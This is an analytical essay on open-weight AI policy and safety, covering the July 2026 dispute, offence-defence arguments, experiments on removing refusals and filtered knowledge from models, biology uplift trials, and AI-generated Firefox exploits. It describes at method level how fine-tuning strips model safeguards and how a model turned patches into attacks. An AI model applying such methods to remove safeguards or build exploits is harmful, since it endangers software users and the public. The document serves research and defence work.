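Finding a flaw is useful only if someone can act on it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's comparison of open-source software with armies. Publishing code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers can repair them. Armies don't publish the locations of their land mines, because they have little to learn from outsiders. Outsiders can examine a downloadable model closely, as they can open-source software, but its developer can't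 repair the copies other people already have.

Scrutiny also doesn't require giving everyone the weights. Bostrom favours letting outside researchers work on safety when this wouldn't reveal too much sensitive information. A few dozen teams with deep access might find most of the faults that a public release would expose, though nobody can be sure. However, a developer that chooses its own reviewers may choose lenient ones.

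### The dispute of July 2026

AI companies argued about this publicly in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free downloadable model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). On 24 July, opponents of such restrictions published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

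The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they deny that closed models are safe by default, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not be able to tell when they fail. They argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks that use advanced AI.

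Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in a post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights were open. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army and secret police. Like Musk in 2015, Amodei was worried about concentrated power, but he wanted to keep advanced chips from such governments, whereas Musk wanted to give everyone AI.

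Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses. He did not agree that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted pre-release tests to settle the question.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The signatories did not claim that access necessarily favours defenders, and they discussed attacks on computers without mentioning biology, Amodei's main example. Their point about single points of failure is also less decisive than it looks, because if thousands of hospitals download the same model, they all have its flaws. Using a variety of models would reduce this risk, whether they are open or closed.

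Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run AI models, so it gains when more models are in use. Forlini suggests that open models could become Nvidia's main source of customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit, another signatory, builds its services on other companies' models and would like cheaper ones. Free models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to sell shares to the public.

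OpenAI's signature is therefore a little surprising. Forlini suggests that the company may have feared letting the government decide which models companies can offer, a few weeks after the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Amodei opposed a ban that, he wrote, would protect American AI companies from competition. But he also wanted to restrict chip sales to China and stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another. Both measures would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. These interests are a reason to read both texts carefully, but they aren't evidence about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, which depends on the kind of attack.

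### Software flaws, where a patch can spread quickly

In international relations, the offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge, asking whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have learned it anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain little if no good defence exists or it is hard to get people to adopt one.

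Software flaws are well suited to publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, automatic updates deliver it to users, and it removes the flaw completely. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy would not keep it from them for long.

A simple calculation shows how AI might affect this. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and everyone immediately installs every patch. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss. If attackers find a share *a* of the flaws and defenders find a share *d*, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*).

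| Share attackers find | Share defenders find and patch | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 |

When attackers and defenders have equally good tools, improving those tools helps attackers at first and defenders later. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe reached a similar conclusion about investment in cybersecurity. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their work, extra investment by both sides tends to benefit the attacker when overall investment is low, but this changes when overall investment is high.

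The calculation also supports the July letter's point that defenders need tools at least as good as the attackers'. If attackers have a tool that finds 90% of flaws and defenders have one that finds 50%, attackers can use 45 of every 100 flaws. Giving defenders the better tool reduces this to 9. But if attackers have only the weaker tool, giving the better one to defenders alone leaves just 5 usable flaws, and releasing it to everyone raises the number to 9. So everyone should have the better tools only if attackers already have them, or if restrictions would also keep them from many defenders.

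The assumption that everyone installs patches is unrealistic. An organisation that never installs them is exposed to every flaw that attackers find, so better tools on both sides could raise the number of flaws usable against it from 10 to 99. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations that lag behind in this way. Hospitals and power companies may also be slow to adopt AI tools for defence because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, there is no standard way to assure the quality of such tools, whereas attackers can try them without that assurance.

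The assumption of independent searches may also fail. If both sides download the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the outcome will depend on who finds them first and how quickly patches spread. This is a reason to give defenders a head start, as Davidson and colleagues propose. Defenders have some advantages even without one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that they can run a large model on their own machines and scan a gigabyte of their own software, while an intruder who tried this inside their network would risk detection. But intruders may be able to hide from AI defenders by deceiving them.

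Wide access would be safer against software attacks only if defenders searched for vulnerabilities at least as early and as thoroughly as attackers, most organisations installed patches quickly, and attackers would have had similar tools even without wide access. These conditions might hold for a large cloud company but fail for a small hospital.

Physical systems are harder to repair than software. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the whole master-key system, which no automatic update could do.

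### Pathogens, where defence can take years

Engineered pathogens are even harder to defend against. Some viruses still have no vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case. His example of a good case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving scientists the same model might shorten the search for a vaccine, but someone would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

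Keeping a better model in reserve might not help much either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts properties of proteins. Even a very capable one may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A closed developer with a six-month lead could therefore still be unable to protect people from what others do with older models.

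For wide access to be safer here, at least one of the following would probably have to be true:

- The model adds little to what attackers can already do, perhaps because they lack laboratory skills or materials that it cannot supply.
- Defences that work against unfamiliar pathogens, such as filtered air and good protective equipment, are already in place.
- Scientists and manufacturers can develop a treatment or vaccine and distribute it before the pathogen spreads widely.

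Amodei's scenario assumes that all of these are false. People who support wide access could reasonably dispute the first assumption, because someone who knows how to make a virus may still be unable to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication most helps people who can apply a discovery but could not have discovered it themselves. In biology this group may be small today, but an AI that guided a beginner through each step and corrected mistakes could make it much larger.

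The number of holders then matters a great deal. Bostrom imagines an organism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. He expects that in a world with many independent actors, someone will eventually release it by accident, for blackmail, in a war, or out of a wish to destroy the world. Suppose each holder has a one in a million chance per year of releasing it, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance of a release in a given year is about 0.001%. With a million holders it is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues similarly that one person who releases a capable AI agent without safeguards might be enough to cause a permanent loss of control.

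An open-weight release makes every downloader an independent holder in this sense. A hosted service may have just as many users, but its operator can try to refuse dangerous requests.

Bostrom concludes that the world may need strong global coordination, and that this may be easier if fewer actors have advanced AI at first. He calls a world with a single highest decision-making agency a singleton. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, because many people could control it together. But a small group that had the most powerful AI might prefer to keep control to itself, and Bostrom leaves open how everyone else could make it share control.

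## Experiments on whether downloadable models can be kept safe

People who argue against giving everyone a powerful model assume that it could help someone do great harm. If a developer could release a model that was good at programming and medicine but useless for making a pandemic virus, it would matter much less how many people had it. Developers have tried to do this by training finished models to refuse dangerous requests or suppress dangerous knowledge, and by keeping models from learning that knowledge at all.

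### Whether trained-in safeguards survive

A model's refusals are easy to remove. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers gave the model some further training, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and still did about as well on general tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers had OpenAI's own tools, but outsiders had already published "uncensored" versions of other open-weight models.

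Suppressing a model's knowledge of a subject hasn't worked much better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer (each step adjusts the weights once) consistently undid the effects of existing methods. A likely reason is that training a finished model mostly changes its behaviour superficially and leaves the underlying abilities in the weights, so more training can quickly reverse the change.

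O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. It soon stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents might therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, reports the most recent of these measurements. The researchers tested a method that makes a model's output on forbidden subjects close to random. Fine-tuning on 512 short passages mostly reversed the effect. Their model was tiny by current standards and they tried only one method of this kind, but the result fits the earlier ones.

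None of this proves that a durable safeguard of this type is impossible, but it would have to withstand the most skilled person who attacks it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with people who don't know how to make one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If further training mostly uncovers what is still in the weights, it should be harder to add knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. They wanted the models to learn as much as usual about everything except biology relevant to weapons.

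Their filter had two stages. The first looked for suspicious terms and accepted more than 90% of documents without further review. In the second, a small language model scored the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed dangerous. The scoring used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with several suspicious terms, roughly 8–9% of the total.

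The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that could be used for good or harm. The original test is easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. So they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and in one version they scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare them. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense seemed unaffected.

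The filtered models also resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Training on Wikipedia did not restore the missing knowledge either.

This is a real improvement, but 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who could do that could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The dataset and tests they used had cost their creators over $200,000, even though the material was fairly harmless. Text about real weapons might be much harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting it could stop an amateur, but probably not a government or a wealthy group with a few biologists.

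Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. The researchers note that someone who can find a document can also read it without a model's help. That is reassuring if the danger lies in a single fact, but less so if a future model can combine hundreds of papers into a plan that the user could not have made.

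Filtering also does not seem to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request. In other experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. The researchers also tried teaching their own models false biology, but this did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

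The filtered models were far weaker than the best downloadable ones, and they could only process text. Some evidence exists for a larger model, but it is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would suggest. Halving the data may be too little, since O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything relevant.

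### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A model without knowledge of dangerous biology is also less useful to vaccine researchers. A developer could train one version for them and another for everyone else, but training several leading models would be extremely expensive. Roland and colleagues wanted to achieve the same result with a single training run.

The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives a model a large core and a small extra module for each restricted subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, the core learns from it only some of the time, and the other extra modules are off. The developer can later delete the virology module, which removes much of what the model learned about virology.

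Roland and colleagues measured how much remains by comparing the altered model with an ordinary one at different points in the ordinary model's training. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If the altered model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary one did after 3,000 steps, its score (the compute ratio) is 3,000/10,000, or 0.3. Ideally the score would be at least 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for those it wants to remove.

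The first experiment used a small model trained on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters standing in for restricted subjects. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, almost the same as the 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one of the removed topics, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. A small model can score this high without learning the removed topic because much of what it learns from any story is how English works, and it can learn that from the other stories.

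Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. GRAM did about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the compute needed to train all five. In further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and ordinary filtering removed a subject more completely in larger models.

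GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. Its average score on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). The researchers think that once a module begins to specialise in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This could matter in practice because no developer can label billions of documents perfectly.

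The attack on GRAM was fairly weak, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data or computing power could recover some of what they removed. They also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Some dangerous abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them. Cybersecurity seems a likely example, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack.

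Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete dangerous modules before releasing a model's weights, but they did not test such a release. A developer might also keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted scientists. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic cited this research as an example of methods that may be promising for making open-weight models safer. That seems fair, but a model with 5 billion parameters is still much smaller than the ones people are worried about.

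### What a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss

Since other people can remove a model's refusals, a developer that wants to know how dangerous a release is should test the model without them and find out how much more dangerous an expert could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mainly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at attacking computers, and did not release the resulting models.

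The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars for computing, but not enough money to build a comparable model from scratch. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3).

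| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
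| Explaining failures in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with web access |

Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might slightly increase what people could do with open-weight models in biology. Their comparison may overstate the increase, because they did not give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training.

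The training did little to improve the model's ability to carry out computer attacks. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

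An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but someone breaking into a live system would risk detection.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal group of safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The company also found that on most biology tests, a model that people could already download scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

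This is much better evidence than refusal rates, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the study. But OpenAI ran most of the tests and judged the results of a release it wanted to make. Its comparison with o3 also leaves little room for error. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry. If o3 was only slightly below the threshold, gpt-oss may have been too. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High.

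### Whether a model helps a beginner in the laboratory

A high score on a biology test does not show that a model would help someone make a virus. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the experts could also have done the lab work themselves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI models help novices perform better in biology. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were closed, but the study used them without their usual safety filters, so the results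 are a reasonable guide to what a downloadable model of similar ability would add.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone, without written procedures, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core of the trial was three tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

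Four people with access to models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help with some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and on average they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

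Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Their 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a fivefold improvement but not against a twofold one.

The interval is wide partly because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence about 64% of the time. Other specialists also overestimated the success rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting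 records before the results came out. The respondents predicted 12% without models and 27% with them.

It is still a little surprising that the models did not help more. Participants asked an average of 23 questions a day, but the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and materials. A beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Some participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph to a model.

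Beginners gain much more from models when working on a computer than in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models were from roughly the same period as those in the laboratory trial. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which also suggests that people were not using them as effectively as they could.

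About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the case for keeping models closed, because a downloadable model adds less danger if people can already get such information from hosted ones. Better safeguards on hosted models would strengthen that case.

Other trials have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies from 2023 to 2026, including two laboratory trials from 2025 with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of an effect, and the other found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive. Another trial found that access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53, compared with 1.70 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that the benefit grows as models improve.

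Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the results could be different now. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that is about right, anyone could download a model as capable as those in the trial by mid-2026, and we can learn little from the trial about the stronger models that follow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a member of the trial team, recommends new trials every six months and the first pilot studies of how much models help experts. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world.

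The experiment may have been easier or harder than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask a friend for help, or have a biology degree.

### Testing before a release that nobody can reverse

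Because a developer can't recall released weights, it has to anticipate in its tests what people will do with the model for as long as copies exist. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they found, including giving it better software tools, combining it with other models, and training it on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. People can still try all of these, along with methods nobody had thought of in 2025.

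David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), which quotes him, gives an example from the same month. Even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately well-funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model is closed, Anthropic can keep testing it and restrict it if necessary. The limits of testing are a problem for the proposal to settle the dispute over open weights with tests before release. Such tests may give a good reason to stop a release, but a model that passes them may still turn out to be dangerous.

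These results are even harder to apply to AGI. Filtering works best when a model can neither look up the missing knowledge nor work it out. Even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information that a researcher gave them. An AGI could presumably search the scientific literature, combine what it found and help design experiments. Leaving a few subjects out of its training might delay a determined user but seems unlikely to stop one for long. Better models might also make fewer of the mistakes that held back the novices in the laboratory, and machines could take over some of the manual work.

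The experiments also concern misuse, mainly in biology and computer attacks, and do not test whether a downloaded AGI would pursue goals that its user never gave it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves out the risk of losing control of AI because its authors see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring when nobody has an AGI to test. A developer that is unsure can keep a model closed and release it later, though people would go without the benefits of open weights in the meantime.

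## What released models show about misuse, defence and the lead of closed models

Keeping a dangerous model closed protects people only until somebody else releases the weights of a similar one. Most estimates for 2026 put that delay at three to seven months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

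The word "significantly" makes a big difference to the estimated lag. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). By score alone, it was at least five months behind at release. But its plausible range was 148 to 159, so the looser test could match it with newer models.

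The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It tested models on specific tasks and, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, on simulated networks. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

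Others have measured GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, or its August successor, GLM-5.3. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked for the closed models closest to GLM-5.2 in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a similar comparison using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a version of Epoch's index that measures hacking. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.3.

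| Model | Ability | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | Kumari |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |

A model can rival the frontier in general ability and still be well behind at hacking, as Kimi K3 was in July. AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks. But it was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest stages of building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

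The choice of test can greatly change the measured lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding known flaws, and beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would make the lag zero. But Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* finds that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that factor applied to Epoch's May estimate, the true lag would be nearer eight months than four. However, private testers often use open-weight models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly and so exaggerate the gap.

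### Models that the public has not seen

All these comparisons start from the date a closed developer releases a model. Developers have usually had the model for some time by then, and Epoch notes that they do not always release their best models. The real lead is therefore probably longer than the measured one, but outsiders can rarely tell by how much.

METR's researchers worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the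 use of AI in Anthropic's own research, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier, partly because METR included unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, in spring 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace.

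METR did not measure Anthropic's lead over open-weight models, but a calculation shows how doubling the pace of progress could affect it. Suppose closed developers start four months ahead and move twice as fast for a year, while open-weight developers keep to the old pace. At the end of the year, open-weight models have the abilities that closed models had eight months earlier. The lag has doubled, but the difference in ability has quadrupled, to 16 months of progress at the old pace. A lag in months can therefore understate how much stronger closed models are.

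This example probably exaggerates, because open-weight developers can use AI in their research too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. The 1.4 figure seems more relevant to the lead of closed developers as a group.

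Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, concedes that this makes METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of handing others "a roadmap". Bostrom's argument about leads supports the second reason. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. Still, the public now knows roughly how fast Anthropic is moving without learning how it does so, and in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, prompt news of a rival's progress helps developers slow down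 together.

### What a few months are worth

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately used its lead for defence by giving only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

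One of these defenders was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to the model and partly to the company's engineers, who had become much better at steering such models and filtering out false alarms.

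By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at some of this work. Anthropic's researchers tested both models on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Defenders therefore had about four months before a model with similar ability at this kind of task was available to everyone.

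That was not long enough to make Firefox safe from GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so an attacker can read a fix, work out what was wrong with the old code and attack people who still have it. GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a webpage that could read files from a visitor's computer if the visitor simply opened the page.

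The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took only 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, after the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparations and trial runs. They spent a similar amount on Chrome but failed to break it. The model also needed a second, unpublished flaw for the latest versions of Firefox. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

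Even hundreds of repairs do not make a browser secure, because programmers keep adding code and each fix they publish can give attackers a clue about the flaw. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 worked faster than that. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping each fix private until it is ready to go out. They say they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

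Some people thought the head start was already over in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI's offensive abilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users. They were right about the direction but a little early. The best open-weight model for hacking at the time was probably GLM-5.2, which failed every task in one of Anthropic's tests of exploit building, while GLM-5.3 later succeeded at 4%. The difference is small, but an attacker needs only one working exploit. Two extra months may have helped a company like Mozilla, which was repairing flaws every day, but probably helped organisations that install updates late much less.

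### Why a lead over open models is not a lead over rivals

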